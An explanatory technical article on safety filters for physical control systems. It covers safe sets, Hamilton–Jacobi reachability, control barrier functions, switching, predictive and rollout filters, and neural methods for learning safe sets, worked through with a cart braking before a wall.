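# Neural safety filters and their use as a baseline for learned safe controllers

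## What is a safety filter, and what problem does it solve?

A safety filter is a component of a control system that checks each action before a machine carries it out, and changes any action that would make a failure unavoidable. Engineers have put such filters on aircraft, cars, drones and walking robots. A separate controller performs the task, such as flying a route or steering a car, and the filter intervenes only when that controller proposes a dangerous action. In a neural safety filter, a neural network provides the boundary between safe and unsafe situations, the emergency manoeuvre, or the correction itself. Some researchers instead train one network to both perform the task and stay safe, and they often compare it with an ordinary controller that has a filter attached.

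### A cart and a wall

A cart rolling along a straight track towards a wall can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The cart's *state* is a set of numbers sufficient to predict its motion, here its distance from the wall, p, and its speed towards the wall, v. The *action* is what the controller can choose at each moment, here an acceleration u of at most 5 m/s² in either direction. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and a controller is a policy running on a machine. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, adds a *reward*, which is a score for each step. The policy is trained to increase the expected total reward.

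Suppose the reward favours reaching a loading mark just short of the wall as fast as possible. A policy that learns from this reward alone will accelerate hard and brake late. This policy is the *nominal controller*, the controller that proposes actions for the task and may be unsafe. The *failure set* contains the states that the cart must never enter, which here are those in which it has run into the wall.

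At 10 m/s the cart needs v²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop under full braking. If it is 8 metres from the wall at that speed, it has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a collision. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, use the same braking limit and call such states "potential collision states". A device that detected only contact could not prevent the collision, and one that braked at a fixed distance would act too late for a fast cart and needlessly early for a slow one. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule now can still steer a system into a state where disaster is certain.

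### Safe sets and the safety value function

Whether the cart is safe therefore depends on what it can still do. A *safe set* is a collection of states, all outside the failure set, such that once the system is in the set, some policy can keep it there forever. Small safe sets are easy to find. For example, the states in which the cart is stopped short of the wall form a safe set, because the cart can stay stopped, but a filter that kept the cart in that set would never let it move. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that describes the field's competing schemes in a common vocabulary, gives the example of overcautious prototype self-driving cars that gave up and took the exit when they could not merge into moderately busy traffic.

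A designer wants the *maximal safe set*, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure for all time. For a cart moving towards the wall, these are the states in which the stopping distance, v²/10, is no greater than p.

The *safety value function*, V, replaces the yes-or-no question with a number. A margin g measures how far a state is from failure, which for the cart is the distance p. V is the smallest margin that will occur from a given state onwards if the controller acts as well as possible against the worst-case disturbance. If V is positive, the system can avoid failure, and if V is negative, failure is unavoidable. V is zero on the boundary of the maximal safe set. With no disturbance, V = p − v²/10 while the cart approaches, and V = p when it stands still or backs away. At 12 metres and 10 m/s, the cart has 2 metres to spare, while at 8 metres and the same speed,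 V is −2. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) derives the same boundary for a car with a braking limit of one unit.

A state's value depends on the disturbances the designer assumes. If a slippery floor can reduce the cart's braking by up to 1 m/s², the stopping distance from 10 m/s grows to 12.5 metres. The state that had 2 metres to spare now has a value of −0.5, even though the cart's position and speed are the same.

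Few machines allow a formula like the cart's. For the rest, V has to come from a recursion, which Hsu and colleagues trace to Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician who studied pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

Here x is the state, f the dynamics, u the action and d the disturbance. The margin the controller can keep is the smaller of the current margin and the best margin it can secure from the next state, assuming the most harmful disturbance for the action it chooses. A computer starts with V = g and applies the rule repeatedly. The first pass finds states one step from unavoidable failure, the second finds states two steps away, and the danger zone spreads backwards from the wall until the values settle. Control engineers call this method Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, after the differential equation that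 replaces the recursion in continuous time.

### The monitor, the intervention and the perfect filter

According to Hsu and colleagues, every filter has a *monitor*, which checks whether the proposed action is dangerous, and an *intervention*, which replaces or adjusts the action if it is. Both usually rely on a *fallback policy* designed only to keep the system safe, which for the cart is full braking.

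The simplest monitor predicts the next state and looks up V at that state. In the example of the cart at 12 metres and 10 m/s on a dry floor, the controller acts ten times a second. If the nominal controller proposes to coast, the cart will be 11 metres out after a tenth of a second and will need 10 metres to stop, so the monitor lets the action pass. If the controller proposes full acceleration, the cart will be 10.975 metres out at 10.5 m/s and will need 11.025 metres to stop, which is five centimetres more than it has, so the filter must step in.

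A *perfect filter* intervenes if and only if the proposed action would take the system out of the maximal safe set. It therefore never passes an action that makes failure unavoidable and never blocks a harmless one. A filter that uses a smaller safe set usually blocks some harmless actions, which reduces performance.

The perfect filter depends on the dynamics, the disturbances and the failure set, but not on the task, so the same filter can guard a cautious controller, a reckless one or a human driver. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main practical attractions of safety filters, because engineers can verify a fairly simple safety mechanism once and need not repeat the work when the complicated controller behind it changes.

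"Perfect" here, however, means least restrictive at each step, which need not mean the least interference overall. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues illustrate this in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* with a pendulum that must stay nearly upright while the nominal controller pushes as hard as it can, first one way and then the other, for six seconds. Filters that react to each push as it comes have to correct the controller repeatedly. An idealised filter that knows all future pushes overrides the controller for about the first two seconds and then lets everything through. No real filter has that foresight, since it receives the nominal controller's proposals one at a time.

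### Where the idea came from

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, a system installed on the jets less than two years earlier, detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues, who describe the incident, class the system as *run-time assurance*, the aerospace name for a monitor and a trusted backup around a controller that nobody can fully verify, in this case the pilot.

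Reinforcement learning has a similar method called *shielding*, in which a shield blocks unsafe actions while a policy is still learning. Shields and safety filters have much the same purpose, but *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shields, which designers build on a simplified model with finitely many states, from safety filters, which work on the original, often continuous states.

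The mathematics behind safety filters goes back to 1942, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a set with a smooth boundary exactly when its motion never points outwards at the edge. Isaacs's pursuit games added a worst-case opponent, and reachability analysis grew out of them. A separate line of work led to the *control barrier function*, which is positive inside a safe set and is used to limit how fast the system may approach the edge. According to Wabersich and colleagues, the first controllers that used these functions could not take a task controller's commands into account. A later reformulation made this possible, so barrier functions could be used as filters.

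Hess and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, also calls for supervisory logic that keeps a learned component within preset limits, possibly with a backup that uses no AI.

### Why computing a safe set gets hard

The classical way to store the values of V during the recursion is on a grid over the states. This is easy with two state variables. Wabersich and colleagues solved their pendulum problem on a grid of 101 by 201 points in about a minute on an ordinary laptop. But each additional variable multiplies the number of points. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calculates that, with 101 points per axis, four variables need more than 100 million points and six need more than a trillion, which take up several terabytes. A robot arm has at least two variables per joint, a position and a velocity, so an arm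 with four joints has at least eight.

Better software has raised the limit only a little. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, wrote that the computation becomes intractable at about five dimensions. Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022), in *OptimizedDP*, reached six, which they judged to be the practical limit for a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. Even six dimensions require a coarse grid, because that much memory holds only about four billion double-precision numbers, or roughly 40 points per axis.

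Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a standard three-dimensional pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds on a single workstation graphics card, fast enough to recompute the safe set while a robot moves. A four-dimensional problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 grid points per axis and 220 milliseconds with 51. Weekly and Bayen say that computation time still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that above four dimensions the right tools are still learned approximations or methods that split a system into smaller parts.

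A neural network avoids the grid. It takes a state as input and returns an estimate of V, and training adjusts it at sampled states until the estimates roughly satisfy the recursion or the matching differential equation. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the amount of memory and training that one such method, DeepReach, needs depends mainly on how complicated the value function is and much less on the number of state variables. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, trained networks on problems of up to 80 dimensions, far more than any grid can handle. The designer gives up assurance, because a network may be badly wrong in a region that the training samples missed, whereas a grid solution's numerical errors shrink predictably as the grid gets finer.

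### One policy for both jobs

The alternative is a *learned safe controller*, a single policy that learns the task and safety together and runs without a separate filter. The usual framework is *constrained reinforcement learning*. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit. A common method subtracts the cost, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. The weight increases when the average cost is above the limit and decreases when it is below.

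A limit on expected cost still permits rare catastrophes on individual runs, and Oh and colleagues object to the framework for this reason. If the cart is allowed an average of 0.01 collisions per run, a policy that stops safely 99 times and hits the wall on the hundredth run satisfies the constraint. Late braking earns more reward, so the best policy under the constraint will tend to collide as often as the limit allows. A limit of zero would forbid collisions in theory, but a learner estimates its costs from a finite number of runs, and a thousand runs without a crash are not enough to distinguish a policy that never fails from one that fails once in ten thousand.

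Rare failures may be acceptable for some machines, and Hsu and colleagues give the robot vacuum cleaner as an example. A filter's safety guarantee covers only the dynamics and disturbances that the designer allowed for, so even a perfect filter can fail if the floor is more slippery than the model assumes.

Finding out which approach works better on a given machine takes experiments with a *baseline*, a method that researchers run on the same tasks as their own for comparison. Feng and colleagues, for instance, compared their networks with three earlier learned solvers, using the official code for each and tuning the settings carefully. Almost any new method can look good against an untuned baseline. For a learned safe controller, an obvious baseline is a nominal controller with a safety filter, run on the same machine with the same task and failure set.

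## What does a filter do to the nominal controller's action?

Safety filters differ in how they detect danger and in what they do to a dangerous action, so "a nominal controller with a safety filter" can describe several different baselines. For example, one filter brakes hard at the last moment before a wall, while another reduces the acceleration much earlier.

A cart with rounder numbers makes the differences easy to calculate. The wall now stands at position p = 1 metre, so the remaining distance is 1 − p. The cart moves towards the wall at speed v, and its acceleration a can be anything from −1 to 1 m/s². Full braking takes v²/2 metres, so as long as v is above zero the safety value is

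h = 1 − p − v²/2

When the cart is at p = 0.5 with v = 0.8, h = 0.18, which means it could brake now and stop 18 centimetres short of the wall. From this point on, the nominal controller commands full acceleration, a = +1.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides the monitors that detect danger into two types. A value-based monitor evaluates a function such as h, which the designer has worked out in advance. A rollout-based monitor instead simulates what would happen next.

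### Switching to a fallback action

In the simplest intervention, the filter replaces a dangerous action with the fallback action, which for the cart is full braking. Hobbs and colleagues give a version for a controller that acts in discrete steps, where the filter uses the fallback whenever the predicted next state lies outside the safe set.

Suppose the controller acts ten times a second. One step of full acceleration would take the cart to p = 0.585 and v = 0.9, where h = 0.01, so the filter lets the action through. A second step would take it to p = 0.68 and v = 1, where h = −0.18, so the filter brakes instead. Full braking keeps h at 0.01, because the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the remaining distance. The filter therefore rejects every further request to accelerate, and after nine steps of braking the cart stops one centimetre from the wall.

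The prediction is essential here because a filter that used only the current state would compute h = 0.01 at the second decision and allow another tenth of a second of full acceleration. The cart would then be at p = 0.68, and even full braking would end in a collision at 0.6 m/s. A filter that monitored the cart continuously could wait until h reached exactly zero, but real filters work in steps and with approximate values. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) simulated a blimp flying among obstacles, and a switching filter let it clip them slightly for this reason. A common remedy is to intervene while the value is still slightly positive. Wabersich and colleagues used a threshold of 0.02 in their pendulum test.

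A monitor can also assign a value to each action in each state, so it does not need to predict the next state separately. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) uses such a monitor for rules about the order and timing of events as well as for forbidden regions. The filter intervenes only when the proposed action would make the rule impossible to satisfy.

Switching does not change the nominal controller's action for as long as possible, but its interventions are abrupt. If the fallback moves the system back into the interior of the safe set, the filter returns control, the nominal controller drives the system toward the boundary again, and the action flips rapidly between the two, which engineers call *chattering*. This would happen to the cart if its brakes were a little stronger than the model assumed, because braking would then raise h. In the pendulum test, a switching filter with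 a small safe set derived from a simplified model chattered badly. A filter with a nearly maximal safe set chattered less because it intervened less often.

A designer can reduce chattering by keeping the fallback active for a minimum time, although a long minimum leaves little time for the nominal controller to operate. Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision system, holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Borquez and colleagues tried a gentler form of switching, in which the filter responds at the boundary by selecting the action closest to the nominal one among those that keep the safety value from falling. This would not help the cart, whose only safe action at the boundary is full braking, but a vehicle that can also steer may have more than one safe action available.

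### Projecting the action with a control barrier function

A control barrier function allows the filter to start earlier and act more gently. The CBF condition limits how fast the safety value may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designer chooses the *gain* α, which is a positive number. (In the general theory, any increasing function of h that is zero at zero can replace αh.) Deep inside the safe set, h is large and the condition allows it to fall quickly. Near the boundary, h can fall only slowly, and at the boundary it cannot fall at all. If the condition always holds, h shrinks no faster than exponentially and never becomes negative.

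For the cart, dh/dt = −v(1 + a), so the condition becomes an upper limit on acceleration:

a ≤ αh/v − 1

At p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, h/v is 0.225. With α = 1, the acceleration limit is −0.775, so the filter replaces the nominal controller's full acceleration with fairly hard braking. With α = 5, the limit is 0.125, and the cart may still speed up a little. With α = 10, the limit is 1.25, which is more than the cart's maximum acceleration, so the nominal action passes unchanged.

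To apply the condition to other machines, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step. It requires dynamics in which the action enters linearly, dx/dt = F(x) + G(x)u, where x is the state and u the action. The CBF quadratic program (CBF-QP) is then:

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖²
subject to ∇h(x)·(F(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −αh(x), with u within the machine's limits

The program finds the allowed action closest to the nominal action u_nom. For a single constraint there is a formula. Write c for ∇h·G, which measures how strongly each part of the action affects h, and b for ∇h·F + αh. The constraint is then c·u + b ≥ 0, and the solution is:

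u = u_nom, if c·u_nom + b ≥ 0
u = u_nom − c(c·u_nom + b)/‖c‖², otherwise

The constraint divides the action space along a flat boundary, and the formula's second line moves a forbidden action to the nearest point on that boundary. For the cart with α = 1, c is −0.8 and b is −0.62. The nominal action gives c·u_nom + b = −1.42, so the correction is 0.8 × 1.42/0.64 = 1.775, which lowers the action from +1 to −0.775, as before. The formula doesn't include the machine's limits, so it is valid only if the result lies within them.

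Unlike a perfect filter, the CBF-QP sometimes changes a harmless action. With α = 1 it brakes the cart at p = 0.5, although, as we saw with the switching filter, another tenth of a second of full acceleration would have been harmless. The gain α determines how often this happens. As α approaches zero, the limit on acceleration approaches −1, and the cart must brake fully whenever it moves towards the wall. As α grows, the filter behaves more like a switching filter.

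Borquez and colleagues saw the same range of behaviour in their blimp. With a gain of 0.75 it took a long, winding route to its goal, and with a gain of 4 it passed close to the obstacles. It stayed clear of them throughout at both settings, which it did not quite do under the switching filters, but solving the program took more computing time. In a related test, a filter had to make a simulated rocket reach its landing pad in time. The total cost of the flight fell as the gain rose to about 1, then slowly increased, because a permissive filter leaves high-cost corrections to the end. Borquez and colleagues still recommend a high gain, since it keeps most of the smoothness and needs little tuning.

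### Why the distance to the wall is not enough

The plain distance, 1 − p, ignores stopping distances and fails as a barrier function for two reasons.

The first is that the derivative of 1 − p is −v, which does not contain the acceleration. The CBF condition becomes v ≤ α(1 − p), and no action can change whether it holds at that instant. With α = 1, the speed limit at p = 0.5 is 0.5 m/s. The cart is already moving at 0.8 m/s, so the program has no solution. With α = 5, the limit is 2.5 m/s, and every action satisfies the condition, including full acceleration. If the cart keeps accelerating, it first violates the condition at about p = 0.78 and v = 1.1 m/s, when it needs about 60 centimetres to stop and has only 22 left.

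The function 1 − p has *relative degree* two, meaning that it must be differentiated twice before the action appears. A standard fix, the higher-order CBF, turns the speed limit into a new barrier function, α(1 − p) − v. Its derivative contains the acceleration, which the filter can then constrain.

The second problem remains, because neither function accounts for how hard the cart can brake. Half a metre from the wall, the repaired function with α = 5 still treats 2.5 m/s as safe, although the cart can stop from no more than 1 m/s. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (Serlin et al., 2023) shows that, for the same system on a track of unlimited length, the repaired function is valid only for α = 0, which forbids any movement towards the wall. On a track only one metre long, α = 1 also works, but it limits the cart to 0.5 m/s half a metre from the wall, where 1 m/s would be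 safe.

The function h = 1 − p − v²/2 solves both problems because it contains the speed and the braking limit. Where no such formula exists, a neural network can supply h. Many papers on control barrier functions ignore actuator limits, as So and colleagues note. A filter designed that way can look sound in theory but require more braking than the machine can deliver.

### Planning a trajectory to a safe place

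A *predictive filter* needs a model of the dynamics and a small *terminal safe set* instead of a function that covers the whole safe set. In the terminal safe set, a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the cart, this set can be the states in which it stands still short of the wall. The cart only has to be able to reach the set, not stay in it.

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) formulates the filter as an optimisation over a plan of the next N actions. The plan must start from the current state, follow the dynamics, respect the limits on states and actions at every step, and end in the terminal safe set. Among such plans, the filter looks for the one whose first action is closest to the nominal action. It applies only that first action, keeps the rest of the plan as a backup, and plans again at the next step.

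When the filter makes ten decisions a second and plans two seconds ahead, it accepts full acceleration at p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, because the cart could still stop at p = 0.99. At the next decision it brakes at about 0.88 m/s², slightly less than the switching filter's full 1 m/s², because planning finds the mildest action after which the cart can still stay safe.

The length of the plan strongly affects how much a filter changes the nominal controller's actions. In half a second, the brakes can slow the cart by only 0.5 m/s, so a filter with a half-second plan would limit the cart to that speed however far it was from the wall. Wabersich and colleagues observed the same effect with their pendulum. A predictive filter with a 20-step plan changed the nominal controller's actions less than any other practical filter in the test, while one with a 2-step plan changed them most. The 20-step filter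 needed several orders of magnitude more computation than the simpler methods.

Once the filter has found a plan, it can normally find another at the next step by dropping the action it has just applied and adding one that keeps the system in the terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow terminal sets that the system may later leave, in which case a new plan of full length may not exist. Their algorithm then shortens the planning horizon by one step each time, so that the system can finish the old plan before the terminal controller takes over. When the model is uncertain, they tighten the limits on the planned states so that the real system stays safe with a chosen probability.

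### Simulating the fallback before accepting an action

Optimising a trajectory at every step may be too slow. A *rollout filter*, or backup filter, only has to simulate one. It runs the model forward with the nominal action for one step and with the fallback policy after that. If the simulated system avoids failure and ends in a terminal safe set, the filter lets the nominal action through. Otherwise it applies the fallback policy.

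For the cart, this gives the same decisions as the switching filter, without any formula for h. The first simulated run stops at p = 0.99, so the filter accepts the action. The second would stop at p = 1.18, beyond the wall, so the filter brakes. The agreement depends on the fallback being the best one available. If the fallback braked at only 0.5 m/s², the cart would need 81 centimetres to stop after the first step of acceleration, so the filter would reject a harmless action.

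The fallback does not have to be trustworthy. Hobbs and colleagues point out that it can be a neural network or any other black box, because the simulation checks each manoeuvre before the system depends on it. If a new manoeuvre fails, the system can carry out the last one that passed. But the filter depends on the accuracy of the simulation, and model errors tend to grow as the simulated run gets longer.

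*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon et al., 2026) compares three filters built on a fallback policy. The first, model predictive shielding, is the procedure just described. The second, gatekeeper, searches many switching times for the longest period the nominal controller could continue before the fallback takes over. The third, the backup CBF, applies a CBF-QP whose barrier function is the smallest safety margin along the simulated fallback manoeuvre.

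In one simulation, a robot had to travel down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback was to hide in a pocket in the side wall. With gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once and then went on to the goal, and the nominal controller was in charge for 87.5% of the steps. Model predictive shielding and the backup CBF kept sending the robot back to the pocket, and it never reached the goal. They left the nominal action unchanged in 55.3% and 28.8% of the steps, respectively.

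Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two unsuccessful filters test for safety. Both check whether the robot could escape by turning back now or a moment from now, but in some states it is safer to carry on and take cover later. They also prove that gatekeeper accepts the nominal action in every state where model predictive shielding does, provided the two share the same fallback and horizon. The percentages are averages over only five trials, but the proof does not depend on them. To gain this advantage, gatekeeper must be able to simulate the nominal controller, for up to ten seconds ahead in this test, which is possible when the controller is a program but not when it is a human driver.

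### What the methods need and when they intervene

The table compares the four methods. Its last column gives the position at which a continuously operating filter would first change the nominal controller's action, assuming the cart starts from rest at p = 0 and the controller always commands full acceleration.

| Filter | Needed in advance | Computed at each step | First intervention on the cart |
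|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on a safety value | Value function over the whole region of operation, and a fallback action | One prediction and one evaluation | p = 0.50 |
| CBF-QP | Valid barrier function with its gradient, and a gain | A small quadratic program | p = 0.09 for α = 1, 0.34 for α = 5, 0.41 for α = 10 |
| Predictive | Model and a small terminal safe set | An optimised trajectory | p = 0.50 with a two-second plan, 0.13 with a half-second plan |
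| Rollout | Model, fallback policy and a small terminal safe set | One or more simulated trajectories | p = 0.50 with full braking as the fallback, 0.33 with half braking |

The first two methods require most of their work before deployment, to find a function that is correct everywhere the machine may go. Each decision then takes little computation. Predictive and rollout filters need much less preparation but more computing power on board. Hobbs and colleagues add that simulation is easier to adapt to change. If an obstacle moves or the machine picks up a load, a rollout filter only needs new simulation parameters, whereas a precomputed safe set may need recalculating.

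A rollout can take little computing time. In the hallway simulation, model predictive shielding took 1.3 milliseconds per decision and gatekeeper took 10.9. Running gatekeeper's candidate trajectories in parallel cut its time to 1.3 milliseconds. The backup CBF took 10.3 milliseconds because it must impose its constraint at many points along the simulated manoeuvre.

A filter that intervenes later interferes less with a nominal controller that would have turned away by itself, but it uses up the margin that would protect against small errors in the model. The developers of Auto GCAS decided by experiment how late the system should intervene. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that pilots would not regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible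 moment. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

### When no allowed action exists

A CBF-QP looks for an action that satisfies the constraint and lies within the machine's limits, but sometimes no such action exists. The cart always has one while h is zero or more, because full braking satisfies a ≤ αh/v − 1. Borquez and colleagues prove more generally that if h is the true safety value function and is differentiable, the program has a solution everywhere in the maximal safe set, whatever the gain. If the barrier function assumes stronger brakes than the machine has, the program can fail even when the machine could still stay safe.

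Outside the safe set, even with the right function, there may be no available action that satisfies the condition. Suppose a slippery patch has left the cart at p = 0.7 with v = 0.8, so that h = −0.02. With α = 1, the condition requires a ≤ −1.025, but the brakes can deliver only −1. An ordinary solver then reports that the problem is infeasible and returns no usable action, so the designer must decide in advance what the machine should do in that case.

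When no action can prevent failure, the filter can still apply the one that does most for safety. The cart would hit the wall at 0.2 m/s under full braking, compared with 0.8 m/s if it coasted.

Another option is to soften the constraint with a *slack variable*, s, which measures the size of the violation. The filter then minimises the change to the nominal action plus a penalty on s. A solution always exists, but it may be a bad one. If the cart's filter minimises (a − 1)² + ws² with a weight w of 1, it chooses a = 0.21, which speeds the cart up towards the wall. The weight has to reach 125 before the filter brakes fully. For predictive filters, Wabersich and colleagues recommend adding a penalty proportional to the slack itself. If the weight on this penalty is large enough, the filter violates the constraints only when it cannot satisfy them. Even then, the system is not guaranteed to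 return to the safe set.

Constraints that could each be met alone can also conflict. For example, an aircraft may be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, and the manoeuvre that avoids one may cause the other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an experimental system that deals with the most critical violation first, as a human pilot would. It pulls up and accepts that the aircraft may leave its permitted airspace.

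## How is a safe set learned when the dynamics are known?

Few machines have a formula like the cart's h = 1 − p − v²/2, so researchers often train a neural network to supply the function that a switching filter or CBF-QP needs. If they know the equations of motion, they can train the network in three main ways.

| Route | What training needs besides the dynamics | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
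| Fitting labels | Example states labelled safe or unsafe | A barrier function |
| Evaluating a policy | A margin g, and some policy to simulate | A barrier function, with the simulated policy as a fallback |
| Solving the Hamilton–Jacobi equation | A margin g, and a way to find the best action at each state | An estimate of the safety value function, whose gradient gives a fallback policy |

### Fitting a barrier to labelled states

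A *neural CBF* is a network h(x) trained to satisfy the definition of a control barrier function. Training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network violates the definition on sampled states. The usual loss adds three penalties, where [z]₊ means z if z is positive and zero otherwise:

on states labelled unsafe: [m + h(x)]₊
on states labelled safe: [m − h(x)]₊
on all sampled states: [−dh/dt − αh(x)]₊

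The labels push h below −m in unsafe states and above m in safe ones. The remaining penalty applies wherever h falls faster than the CBF condition allows. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) uses a margin of m = 1, so that a gap of two units in h separates safe from unsafe states and absorbs errors in the compressed representation its planner uses. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) trains on the labels alone at first, adds the CBF condition later, and calls the whole procedure "somewhat heuristic".

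Suppose the cart's network h initially outputs the distance to the wall. With α = 1, h then fails the CBF condition at p = 0.5 and v = 0.8 for every acceleration. Training can reduce the penalty there only by changing h, for example by making it depend on speed.

The failure set is easy to label, but the designer must also label safe states, which is harder. A cart at p = 0.5 with v = 1.2 has not touched anything, so a designer who checks only for contact would label it safe, but it needs 72 centimetres to stop and has only 50. The network must then be positive at this state and negative at the wall, even though every action takes the cart from one to the other. The CBF condition does not allow h to go from positive to negative, so no function can bring all three penalties to zero. Training in such a case tends to produce a safe set that is too large and breaks the CBF condition, as So and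 colleagues show. If the designer labels too few states safe, the barrier may be valid but far too cautious. With no safe labels at all, the learned set may be tiny or empty.

Researchers have taken safe labels from the system's initial states, or from states where the nominal controller avoids failure for a fixed number of steps. Neither method guarantees that a valid barrier exists. The best labels would come from the maximal safe set, but So and colleagues point out that anyone who can compute that set by reachability analysis already has a barrier and does not need to train one.

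Limits on the actuators make the problem much harder. If the cart had unlimited brakes, almost any function whose derivative contained the acceleration would work, since the filter could always command enough braking. With real brakes, the penalty on dh/dt has to use the best action the machine can perform. Harms, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation*, train a second network alongside the barrier network to propose that action. They discard this second network after training, since its only purpose was to show that a suitable action exists. Their training labels mark only whether a state lies inside an obstacle. To keep the safe set from vanishing, they build the barrier so that one reference state, the origin, is always safe.

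The barrier of Harms and colleagues also takes a laser scan of the surroundings as input, so a flying robot can use it without a map. The filter switches to a new scan only if the robot is inside the safe set defined by that scan. Otherwise it keeps the previous scan and tracks the robot's movement since then.

### Evaluating a policy instead of labelling states

So and colleagues avoid the need to label states as safe by simulating a policy. Let π be any policy that respects the machine's limits, and let V^π(x) be the smallest margin g that will occur if π controls the system from state x onwards. This *policy value function* is a valid control barrier function. V^π is never larger than the current margin, so it is negative throughout the failure set. While π is in control, V^π cannot fall, because it is already the minimum of all future margins. Wherever V^π is positive, π's action therefore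 satisfies the CBF condition for any gain α and respects the machine's limits.

Suppose π brakes the cart at only half strength, 0.5 m/s². The stopping distance is then v², and V^π = 1 − p − v². At p = 0.5 this barrier allows speeds up to 0.71 m/s, whereas the true limit is 1 m/s. The barrier is valid but conservative, and a better policy would give a larger set. With any nominal controller, a filter built on V^π can keep the system safe from every state where π would.

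To train the network, So and colleagues simulate π from many starting states and record the smallest margin during each run and the state at its end. The network then has to satisfy

V^π(start) = min{ smallest g during the run, V^π(end) }

This equation has false solutions. For example, a network that outputs −100 everywhere satisfies it, provided g never falls below −100, because both sides then equal −100. To rule out constant solutions, So and colleagues discount the future, which gives extra weight to the margins early in a run. A discounted function is no longer a barrier, so they reduce the discount to zero as training proceeds.

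The filtered controller can be safer than the policy that produced the barrier, because the CBF-QP may, for example, brake harder than π would. So and colleagues therefore use the filtered controller as the new π and repeat the process, up to three times. In a simulation with two quadcopters that had to stay within radio range of each other and avoid a faster moving obstacle, the initial policy ignored all constraints. Two rounds brought the share of unsafe starting states close to zero, 90% below the next best method. The method also found a much larger safe region than a standard neural CBF did for a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables, whose nominal controller commanded a dive into the ground.

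The proof covers the exact policy value function, which a trained network only approximates. For this reason, So and colleagues state that they can claim no guarantee without checking the network afterwards. A later section covers how far such checks can go.

### Training on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation

A policy value function is only as good as its policy. The safety value function assumes the best possible control, and a network can approximate it directly by solving the continuous-time version of the recursion from the introduction. With a deadline T, let V(x, t) be the smallest margin between time t and T under the best control and the worst disturbance. Then

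min{ g(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + H } = 0, with V(x, T) = g(x)
H = max over u of min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d)

H is the *Hamiltonian*, the fastest rate at which the controller can raise V by moving the system under the worst disturbance. In the equation, V equals g if the current margin is the worst that will occur. If the worst is still ahead, the best control can hold V steady but not raise it.

The cart's formula satisfies the equation once the deadline is far enough away that it no longer matters. As the cart approaches the wall, V = 1 − p − v²/2 changes at the rate −v(1 + a), which full braking (a = −1) makes zero. The other term, g − V = v²/2, is positive, so the minimum of the two is zero.

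DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, turns this equation into a loss. The network takes a state and a time and returns V. Standard software computes the network's exact derivatives, and training reduces the size of the equation's left-hand side, the *residual*, at randomly chosen states and times. It needs no labels and no simulated runs. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe two further ingredients. The network is built from sine functions, and training begins at the deadline, where the answer is known to be g, then works gradually backwards in time. The original version had a separate penalty for errors at the deadline. Later ones write the value as

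V(x, t) = g(x) + (T − t) × N(x, t)

where N is the network's output, so that V equals g at the deadline automatically.

A small residual does not guarantee a good solution. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) tested DeepReach on a drone that moves only vertically between a floor and a ceiling. A grid easily solves this problem, which has two state variables and one adjustable parameter, but DeepReach settled on a physically impossible solution that greatly overestimated the safe set. For a model racing car with seven state variables, its value function never moved away from g, so every state counted as safe unless the car had already left the track.

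Feng, Qiu and Bansal add approximate labels to the loss. To label a sampled state, their program simulates 100 random variations of an action sequence from that state and keeps the one with the largest worst-case margin. It then varies that sequence, repeats the process ten times, and uses the final margin as the label. Near the end of training, the loss also gives 100 times more weight to errors in which the network classifies an unsafe state as safe.

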